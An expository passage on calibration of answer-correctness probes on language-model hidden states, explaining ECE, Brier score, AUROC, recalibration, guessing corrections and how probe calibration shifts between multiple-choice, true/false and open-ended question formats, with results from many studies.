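# Calibration of answer-correctness probes across multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended questions

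## What is a correctness probe, and when is it calibrated?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, which the model uses to produce the next token. A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state as input and estimates the probability that the model's answer is right. Software can use that probability to send doubtful answers to a person, or to stop a long chain of reasoning once the answer is probably right. These uses require the probe to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 should be right.

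Researchers usually check a probe's calibration first on the kind of question it was trained on. In use, however, a probe trained on open-ended questions may have to score multiple-choice answers, and nothing in how people build probes guarantees that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 will still be correct.

### From hidden states to a probability

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, give a full recipe. They took 10,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, answer them. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), and the researchers checked 700 gradings by hand. For every answer they saved the hidden state at one token and one layer. In Qwen3-14B this is a vector h of 5,120 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression:

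p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sum z = w·h + b, called the logit, can take any value. The sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 2.2 gives 0.9. Training finds the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. The cross-entropy is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. Training the probe does not change the language model. Xi and colleagues used separate TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, and for Qwen3-14B they chose layer 24 of 40.

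The penalty does not apply to b, so at the optimum the average score on the training answers equals the base rate, the share of those answers that are correct. The base rate was 0.735 for Qwen3-14B. The probe's constant, b, therefore reflects how difficult the training questions were.

More complex classifiers seem to add little. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several designs on 600 training examples per domain and found that logistic regression was the best calibrated and small neural networks were clearly worse. Xi and colleagues used a much larger training set and found no consistent difference between a neural network and the linear probe. The neural network did slightly worse on TriviaQA and better on another set of factual questions.

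A truth probe can have the same formula as a correctness probe, but its labels are different. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on the hidden state at the last token of factual statements about cities, chemical symbols, inventors and similar topics, each labelled true or false. Those labels are the same whichever model processes the statements, whereas a correctness probe's labels depend on the answers a particular model gave. Whoever assembles the statements also sets the base rate of true ones, while the base rate of correct answers depends on the model's ability.

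### One fact in three formats

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model about the same fact in three ways. The table shows their prompts line by line and marks where a probe can read the model's hidden state.

| | Multiple-choice | True/false | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | `Question: Who was the first president of the United States?` | the same line | the same line |
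| Middle lines | `Choices:` `(A) Barack Obama` `(B) George Washington` `(C) Michael Jackson` | `Proposed Answer: George Washington` `Is the proposed answer:` `(A) True` `(B) False` | none |
| Last line | `Answer:` | `The proposed answer is:` | `Answer:` |
| Right reply | `(B)` | `(A)` | `George Washington` |
| Question-end position | colon after "Answer" | colon after "is" | colon after "Answer" |
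| Answer position | the letter B or the bracket after it | the letter A or the bracket after it | a token of the name, or the one just after it |
| Guessing floor | 1/3 | 1/2 | close to 0 |

The question-end position is the last token of the prompt. The pre-answer position is the last token before the final answer. These are the same token when the model answers immediately, as in these prompts, but not when it reasons in writing first. Xi and colleagues asked for reasoning, then a fixed marker, then the answer with a stated confidence, and took the hidden state right after the marker. Of the seven positions they tried, only this one was stable across models, datasets and sampling settings. The guessing floor is the accuracy that random choice would give, which is 1/k with k options.

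In the true/false format, a correctness probe and a truth probe can have different labels for the same question. Suppose the proposed answer, Barack Obama, is wrong and the model replies `(B)`, for false. The correctness probe's label is 1 because the model is right, but the truth probe's label is 0 because the proposed answer is wrong. The two labels differ exactly when the model replies "false".

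Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor at the question-end position to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. It was a forerunner of today's correctness probes, but they trained the whole language model along with it, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

### Measuring calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as the condition that, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions with confidence p are correct. The definition applies to groups of answers, so a calibrated probe can still be wrong about any single answer. For example, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B which UK city first became a European City of Culture. The model answered York, with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave the model's answer a score of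 0.665. If the probe is calibrated, about a third of the answers with that score are wrong, and this can be one of them.

No finite test has enough answers at every exact score, so the usual measure sorts them into bins of similar scores. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |mean score in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and n the total. Take 100 answers. A probe scores 50 of them 0.9, and 40 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.8. It scores the other 50 at 0.4, and 15 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.3. The gap is 0.1 in both bins and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

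The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome. Here it is (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.36 + 35 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.195. Lower values are better for both measures.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 55 right and 45 wrong answers, which make 2,475 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 1,400 pairs and ties in 925, so the AUROC is (1,400 + 462.5) / 2,475 = 0.753. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

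Low ECE alone is weak evidence that a probe is useful. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a predictor that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They also note that ECE depends on the choice of bins. This affects comparisons between papers, since Xi and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

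Pooling formats can also hide calibration errors. Suppose half the answers with a score of 0.7 come from multiple-choice questions, where 90% are right, and half from open-ended questions, where 50% are right. Overall, 70% are right, so these answers add nothing to the ECE, even though the score is off by 0.2 in each format. A low ECE on a mixture of formats therefore doesn't show that the probe is calibrated on any one of them.

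### Changing the scores without changing the order

Dividing every score in the example by three turns 0.9 into 0.30 and 0.4 into 0.13. The accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.3, so the ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The AUROC stays at 0.753 because the ranking of the answers is unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing change of scores never alters AUROC but can raise or lower the Brier score. A function with flat stretches can alter AUROC because it creates ties.

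*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with the confidence that a forecasting model stated in its text. The two ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence), but the probe was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

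If a monotone change can ruin calibration, another can restore it. This is the idea behind recalibration, which adjusts the scores with a fitted function and leaves the probe alone. Platt scaling, in the form that Guo and colleagues give, replaces σ(z) by

q = σ(a·z + b′)

with two numbers, a scale a and a shift b′, that minimise the cross-entropy on held-out answers. (The prime only keeps the shift apart from the constant inside the probe.) Temperature scaling has one number, T > 0:

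q = σ(z / T)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and no shift, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. For a choice among k options, the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the corresponding form, which divides each option's logit g_i by T before computing the probabilities: p_i = exp(g_i/T) / Σ exp(g_j/T). A temperature above 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle.

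The missing shift makes a practical difference, as the example shows when both methods are fitted to its 100 answers.

| Scores | Group with accuracy 0.8 | Group with accuracy 0.3 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| Divided by three | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.324 | 0.753 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.42 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.753 |
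| Platt scaling, a = 0.86, b′ = −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.185 | 0.753 |
| Constant 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.248 | 0.500 |

Both original scores are too high. Temperature scaling moves every score towards 0.5 or every score away from it, so lowering the 0.9 also raises the 0.4. Platt scaling can lower both. The last row is the constant predictor. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score and AUROC show that its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

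Guo and colleagues state that all this works only if the answers used for fitting and those encountered later come from the same distribution. Changing the question format can break that condition.

### How well probes do on their home format

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of probes with models' own output probabilities, using GPT-J and GPT2-XL, which are small by present standards. It reduced three datasets to two-way decisions: yes/no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true or false assertions (CREAK). The linear probes were trained on pairs of a question and a proposed answer, so they were truth probes. For GPT-J, using the probe instead of the output probabilities raised accuracy from 61.8% to 62.5% on BoolQ, from 84.1% to 88.6% on SciQ and from 50.4% to 71.0% on CREAK. The probes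 were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the output probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu and colleagues concluded that better calibration on uncertain answers explained much of the probes' advantage.

The comparison was uneven, as they acknowledged, because the probes were trained on many labelled examples while the model's outputs used none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that fitting even one number can close part of such a gap. On its own task, recentring the outputs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK, which is about chance, may well reflect a similar bias towards one of the two words.

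*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), is the standard reference on correctness probes for reasoning models. They split long reasoning traces into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, had another model grade those answers, and trained a probe on the hidden state at each chunk's last token, which is an answer position. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often did as well. They used six models, three mathematics datasets and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. They first tested each probe on held-out questions from the dataset it was trained on.

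The paper summarises the result as an ECE below 0.1, which holds for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The other six range from 0.10 to 0.14. Four of those six use AIME, a mathematics competition, where the test had at most 30 problems and as few as 104 chunks, so chance accounts for some of the error.

The only multiple-choice results are on KnowLogic, and they show why ECE is not enough on its own. For the model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's ECE was low on both KnowLogic (0.07) and the mathematics dataset MATH (0.03), but its AUROC was 0.67 on KnowLogic and 0.84 on MATH. About 44% of the intermediate answers on KnowLogic were right, so a constant score of 0.44 would have had a Brier score of about 0.25, only slightly worse than the probe's 0.23. The probe was calibrated largely because its scores stayed near the base rate. KnowLogic differs from MATH in subject as well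 as format, so this result cannot be attributed to the multiple-choice format alone.

The newer probes of Xi and colleagues do better. On open-ended TriviaQA questions, the probe for Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.948, and the probe for Ministral-3-8B had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.919. The confidence that the two models stated in words had ECEs of 0.178 and 0.247, respectively. Xi and colleagues also trained a new probe on Qwen3-14B for multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU, and it reached an ECE of 0.030 and an AUROC of 0.857. Probes can therefore be well calibrated in both formats, at least when they are trained on answers from the format in which they are used.

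## Why can the same score mean different things in different formats?

A probe applied to a new question format keeps the same weights w and constant b, but its scores can become miscalibrated for three reasons. The label "right" may refer to a different event. The model may be right more or less often, which changes the base rate. Or the new wording may produce different hidden states, so the same question gets a different score.

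Each cause produces a different error. If only the base rate changes, the scores are too high or too low, but the questions stay in the right order and one adjustment can correct them all. If the event changes, two questions that should have had the same score before may now need different ones, and no adjustment of the scores can separate them. If the hidden states change, the effect depends on how they move and can range from none to a reversed ranking.

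### Four kinds of right answer

If the question is who was the first president of the United States, the open-ended format requires the model to recall George Washington's name and write it, while the multiple-choice format only requires it to recognise the name in a list. A true/false prompt supplies an answer, such as "Barack Obama", and the model judges whether it is true. A truth probe then estimates whether the supplied answer is true, whereas a correctness probe estimates whether the model's verdict is right.

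When the model replies "false", its reply is correct only if the claim is false, so the truth score and the correctness score add up to 1. A truth score of 0.1 for the Barack Obama claim therefore corresponds to a correctness score of 0.9. If half the claims in a test have a truth score of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the mean truth score is 0.5, but if the model always picks the more likely verdict, the mean correctness score is 0.9.

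*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared the confidence that 11 models stated in words, using both events: that the model's own choice is correct, and that a supplied answer is correct. On the two-option questions of BoolQ, each model chose True or False and gave the probability that its choice was correct. Because only the chosen option was scored, a coherent confidence is never below 0.5; a model with less confidence than that could switch to the other option. On HaluEval, each model was given an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. Any value from 0 to 1 makes sense there, and "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that are true, which is 52.1% for every model.

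Claude Sonnet 4 had similar mean confidence on BoolQ (92.0%) and HaluEval (95.7%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on BoolQ, where it answered 84.3% of questions correctly, and 0.45 on HaluEval. GPT-o3 was well calibrated on both, with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.02. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because HaluEval also has different questions, adds a short passage to each, and uses a prompt that presents the supplied answer as the model's own earlier answer.

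*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares recall and recognition on the same questions. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions. For example, a direct question asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The reverse question asks for whatever the source text mentions first. Of the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Of the other 12 models, 11 also did worse in reverse. When the prompt listed options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model and were easier for nine. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme gap between recognition and recall, in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate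 but did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

A probe trained on multiple-choice answers could reasonably score both a direct question and its reverse at 0.9, because the model recognises both answers. In the open-ended format, the model may answer only the direct question correctly. Recalibration can't separate the two questions because it maps equal scores to the same value.

### What random guessing adds

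The effect on the base rate is easiest to see if the model either recalls an answer or guesses blindly. Let s be the probability that it answers a question correctly without options. With k options it fails to recall the answer with probability 1 − s, and a random choice is then right 1/k of the time. Its accuracy with options is

q = s + (1 − s)/k

A probe that is calibrated with options, and that gives the same scores without them, is overconfident on free answers by (1 − s)/k.

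| Accuracy without options, s | Accuracy with 4 options | Overconfidence | Gap in log-odds | Accuracy with 2 options | Overconfidence | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 1.47 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The error is largest on the questions the model is least able to answer, which are the ones a probe is supposed to flag.

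The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which for a probe's score is the logit z. The usual correction for a new base rate adds one constant to every logit. It works when right answers and wrong answers each keep their typical hidden states and only their proportions change. Guessing violates this condition, because a lucky guess counts as right but comes with the hidden state of a question the model couldn't answer. If o = s/(1 − s) are the odds without options, the odds with options are

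q/(1 − q) = (k·o + 1)/(k − 1)

A constant shift in log-odds multiplies all odds by the same factor, and the "+ 1" makes that impossible here. With four options, subtracting 0.51 from every logit correctly turns 0.625 into 0.5. But it turns 0.325 into 0.22, where the right value is 0.1, and 0.925 into 0.88, where the right value is 0.9. The exact correction comes from solving the formula for s:

s = (q − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

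Benchmarks already use this inverse to adjust accuracies for chance. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the arts, applies it to each question using that question's number of options. *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, sets the chance of a lucky guess to 1/2 for a true/false field, 1/N for a closed list of N options and 0 for free text. The inverse can give impossible values when applied to a probe's scores. With four options, a score of 0.2 becomes −0.07. If the probe is calibrated, the model does worse than chance on such questions, and blind guessing cannot explain that.

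Guessing also lowers AUROC, even when the probe ranks the questions in the same order. For example, if a probe ranks equal numbers of questions with s = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 by their value of s, its AUROC is 0.86 on free answers, 0.78 with four options and 0.74 with two. It falls because lucky guesses have the same spread of scores as wrong answers. A lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe reads the hidden states less well. Guessing may account for part of the low AUROC Zhang and colleagues found on KnowLogic.

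### The formula against measured accuracies

If the formula holds for every question, it also holds for a model's average accuracy, so it can be tested against published accuracies. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways ...* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the same 600 reasoning problems in late 2024. Half came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and half from bAbI, which asks where people and objects are after a series of moves. Each problem appeared as an open-ended question, as multiple-choice questions with five and eleven options, and as a true/false question. The last option was always "Something else".

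The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K for the version in which "Something else" was never the right option. The predictions come from applying the formula to the open-ended accuracy.

| Model | Open-ended | Five options, predicted | Five options, measured | True/false, predicted | Measured, claim true | Measured, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
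| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 96.7 |
| Llama 8B | 75.3 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 87.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 79.3 | 98.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 1B | 48.0 | 58.4 | 10.7 | 74.0 | 47.7 | 37.0 |

With five options, the formula is within three points of the measured accuracy for four of the five models, but some of that agreement looks like luck. With eleven options, the formula predicts that Gemma's accuracy will fall to 62.4%, but it fell to 45.7%, well below its open-ended accuracy. On bAbI with five options, Llama 8B scored 69.7% when the formula predicted 62.9%, and GPT-3.5 scored 38.3% when it predicted 62.1%.

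In the true/false format, Gemma accepted nearly every claim, true or false. It would be right 54% of the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, and 81% of the time if four in five claims were true. The base rate of correct verdicts therefore depends mostly on the share of true claims that the test's creators choose to include.

Song and colleagues also had people check the models' reasoning, which shows how an answer can be right in one format and wrong in another. When "Something else" was the right option for every GSM8K problem, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of them but selected the right option on only 16.7%. Models often picked the number closest to their own result. A correctness probe trained on free answers might well give these cases high scores, even though their multiple-choice label would be 0.

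### Elimination, tempting options and recognition

Models rarely guess blindly. A model that can rule out j of the k options and then guesses is right 1/(k − j) of the time, so options help it more than the blind-guessing formula predicts. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured this by merging the options of several questions about one text into a single list. For the reading test QuALITY, five questions with four options each shared a list of 20. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped from 0.704 to 0.467. The lower chance of a correct blind guess explains only a small part of this drop. The inverse formula gives s = 0.61, and with blind guessing among 20 options the accuracy would be 0.63. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, dropped from 0.955 to 0.923, where the same calculation gives 0.943. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the list with unrelated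 wrong options instead, every model did at least as well as on the original questions, so the length of the list did not cause the drop.

Numerical options can also let a model answer correctly despite a wrong calculation. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models often reached the same wrong value with and without options, then chose the nearest option when options were given.

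Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended answers to the same questions about audio recordings. Only the multiple-choice answer was right in 19% of question-model pairs, and only the open-ended one in 6%. The comparison left out another 39% of pairs, in which the open-ended answer was partly right. The guessing formula doesn't allow for the 6%, since under it a model that recalls an answer always finds it in the list. On one question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic option when they saw the list.

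The effect can be large enough to make accuracy lower in multiple choice than in free text, reversing the usual order. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 55.0% with four lettered options and 71.7% in free text. The inverse formula would have predicted 40% in free text. Shuffling which letter went with each option raised the multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%, so most of the loss came from the original layout of the options.

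Recognition without recall probably matters more than guessing, because it can produce larger gaps. With four options, guessing adds at most 25 percentage points, and less if the model recalls any answers. When *From Small to Large* (2026) removed the options from 2,576 medical questions, the accuracy of its twelve models fell by 24 to 40 points. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two multimodal models scored about 90% with options and 66% without. Even with only two options, guessing would have raised 66% to no more than 83%. Strict grading can widen such gaps. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), exact-match grading lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387.

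Changes to a model can also damage recall while leaving recognition largely intact. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied pruning, which removes part of a model's weights to make it smaller. Open-ended answers lost 0.21 of the accuracy they could lose, while multiple choice lost 0.05. The guessing formula predicts equal shares. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training on a specialised subject. Open-ended accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while multiple-choice scores on MMLU and a medical exam held steady. This comparison is weaker because the questions differ between the formats.

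### When the hidden states move

So far the probe has given a question the same score in both formats. A simplified example with two coordinates, x and y, shows what happens when the scores differ. In the training format, right answers cluster around the point (1, 0) and wrong answers around (−1, 0). Right and wrong answers are equally common, and both clusters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe has the logit z = 2x, which doesn't depend on y. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.92.

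Suppose a new format adds 1.5 to every x. All logits rise by 3, and the score of a wrong answer at the centre of its cluster rises from 0.12 to 0.73. The ranking is unchanged, and subtracting 3 from each logit restores calibration. Adding a constant to every y instead would not change the scores.

A rotation does more harm. If the right answers move to (0, 1) and the wrong ones to (0, −1), the clusters are as far apart as before, but x no longer distinguishes them, so the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. No adjustment to its scores can fix this, but a new probe that reads y would again reach 0.92. A rotation of 60 degrees would leave the old probe with an AUROC of 0.76, and a rotation of 180 degrees would reverse its ranking.

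Hidden states differ between kinds of prompt. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states at the question-end position, and it identified which of three datasets a question came from with 100% accuracy. They attribute this to format, but the datasets also differ in subject and vocabulary, and the two with four options each were still almost perfectly separable. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) is a better-controlled study of probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Making the tone more academic had almost no effect. Training on prompts in which layout and purpose varied independently reduced the error rate to 7.2%.

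Only measurement can show whether a format moves the mean or rotates the direction, and there is evidence of both. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives a clear case of a moved mean. A model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it replied YES every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. Yet the difference between its YES and NO logits, which is a linear function of the last hidden state, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. All the values were on the YES side of the threshold. Four worked examples in the prompt moved them back to the centre and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%. Across 90 variants of the prompt and five models, accuracy closely followed this offset, while the ranking changed much less.

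Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found signs that the truth direction rotates when the prompt format changes. They trained one truth probe on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles. The first probe's AUROC dropped sharply on prompts that included the question, but only at some layers.

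Two probes at right angles to each other can still rank answers similarly. Real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and two weight vectors that differ mainly in the low-variance directions produce nearly the same scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it when comparing two probes. The resulting similarity predicts almost perfectly what AUROC one probe will have on the other's data. It doesn't predict calibration, however, because a shift in the mean score can change calibration without changing AUROC.

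## What happens when a probe moves between multiple-choice and open-ended questions?

An experiment can isolate the effect of question format only if it uses the same questions in both formats. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, using MMLU exam questions with and without their answer options. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers did poorly on open-ended ones, but an estimator whose training also changed the model's hidden states transferred well.

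### The same questions with and without options

Kapoor and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version. These six models are small and old by present standards. In the multiple-choice format, they counted an answer as right if its first token matched the correct letter. In the open-ended format, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to assess whether the free answer matched the text of the correct option.

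Their probe is a small neural network that reads the last layer's hidden state after the frozen (unchanged) language model has processed the question and the proposed answer. Their alternative, LoRA + Prompt, adds a prompt after each answer asking whether it is correct, and uses the model's probability of "yes" as the score. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small matrices to the model's weights and trains them so that this probability predicts correctness. This changes the hidden states, so LoRA + Prompt is not a probe in the usual sense, although the unmodified model still writes the answers.

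Fine-tuning can easily damage calibration. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original ones. Removing the penalty raised the mean ECE from 0.108 to 0.299 but hardly changed AUROC, which fell from 0.716 to 0.702.

Kapoor and colleagues sampled about 20,000 training examples from 16 other datasets, including ARC, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ. They describe the estimators in the transfer test as fine-tuned on open-ended or multiple-choice MMLU, but MMLU is not among the 16 datasets, so they probably mean the format of the training answers. If so, each comparison uses one set of MMLU questions to test two estimators, one trained with answer options and one without. The change of subject between training and testing is the same for both estimators, so the comparison isolates format, apart from the different ways of grading the answers.

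Moving from multiple choice to free answers was harder than the reverse. The frozen probe did not generalise well to free answers, while LoRA + Prompt did almost as well as on the format it was trained on. Even when trained only on multiple-choice answers, LoRA + Prompt did better on free answers than a frozen probe trained on them. Kapoor and colleagues plotted these results without printing the values, and their discussion does not separate ranking from calibration. The experiment therefore shows which estimator transfers better, but not how far off the frozen probe's probabilities were.

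Transfer explains only part of the frozen probe's failure. When trained and tested on the same format, the probe beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions, but good results on free answers required training through the model. Lucky guesses may also explain some of the difference between the two directions of transfer, because they add noise to the labels in multiple-choice training data.

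### What the frozen probe may have learned

A probe can predict correctness without using any information about the answer. For example, if the model usually gets chemistry questions wrong, a probe can give low scores to every question that looks like chemistry. Two experiments by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their frozen probe relied heavily on such patterns.

One experiment used sentence embeddings in place of the hidden states. A separate, general-purpose model computes these vectors from the text alone, so they contain no information about what happens inside the language model that answered the question. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers trained on the embeddings did about as well as the frozen probe.

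In the other, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels. An estimator trained on this data can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not how a right answer differs from a wrong one. It performed about as well as the frozen probe and clearly worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers.

The frozen probe may mostly estimate how hard a question is for the model. That would help explain why it transfers poorly to open-ended questions, since a question that the model finds easy with answer options can be hard without them.

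### Could temperature scaling hide the error?

Kapoor and colleagues applied temperature scaling before measuring ECE, so their calibration results depend on which answers they used to fit the temperature. If a new format doubled every logit, an answer that should score 0.90 would score 0.99. A temperature of 2, fitted on answers in the new format, would correct this completely, and the reported ECE would not reflect the original error. A temperature fitted on the training format would not correct the error, so it would show up in the ECE. Neither temperature could fully correct for a constant added to every logit.

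The paper doesn't state which format supplied these answers in the transfer test. Two details suggest it was the training format. The 2,000 examples set aside for temperature scaling came from the same mix of datasets as the training examples, and a separate test on programming problems also used a temperature fitted on that mix. This isn't conclusive, because Kapoor and colleagues needed training answers in both formats.

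The paper does give numerical values for the programming test. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems from the website LeetCode, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test case. In the baseline, the untrained model is asked whether its solution is correct.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, baseline | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
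| Llama-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Fine-tuning improved ranking for all three models but calibration for only one. The AUROC for Llama-2 7B is very uncertain because it depends on two correct solutions. Programming also differs from exam questions in much more than format. Still, the table shows that the estimator that transferred well between formats can rank answers usefully on a new task even when its probabilities are off by 0.2 to 0.6 on average.

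### How large an error to expect on MMLU

Accuracy in the two formats gives a rough idea of how large the missing calibration errors might be. For any set of answers,

ECE ≥ |mean score − accuracy|

because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel each other in the overall mean but not in the ECE. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024) compared accuracy with and without options on MMLU questions that it had filtered for use in the open-ended format. Accuracy fell by 6 to 13 percentage points across five models when the options were removed. The strongest model fell from 87.3% to 74.8%. If a probe is calibrated with options and its mean score stays the same without them, its ECE on free answers would therefore be at least 0.06 to 0.13 for these models. The error could be larger if the scores also change.

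More recently, *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) used MMLU in both formats with four newer models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its method measures how stable an answer is by pushing the final hidden state in five steps in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely, and recording how the model's output probabilities change. A small classifier turns these measurements into a probability that the answer is right. This reduced ECE by about 55% on average compared with the strongest earlier method.

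Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a different network for each format on separate datasets, one for the single letter of a multiple-choice answer and one for the sequence of tokens in a free answer. Their averages therefore describe networks used on the format they were trained for, and don't show whether a network trained on one format would be calibrated on the other.

### From easy multiple-choice questions to free-answer mathematics

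In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained probes on easy multiple-choice questions and tested them on harder ones and, in one case, on open-ended questions. They studied a problem that grows as models improve. If a model answers nearly every available training question correctly, there are too few wrong answers to train a probe to recognize them.

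To simulate this, they trained linear probes on 1,000 easy questions from SciQ and CommonsenseQA, on which all three of their models scored above 90%. They prompted the models to reason briefly and then give a final answer. One probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the reasoning, and another read it after the answer.

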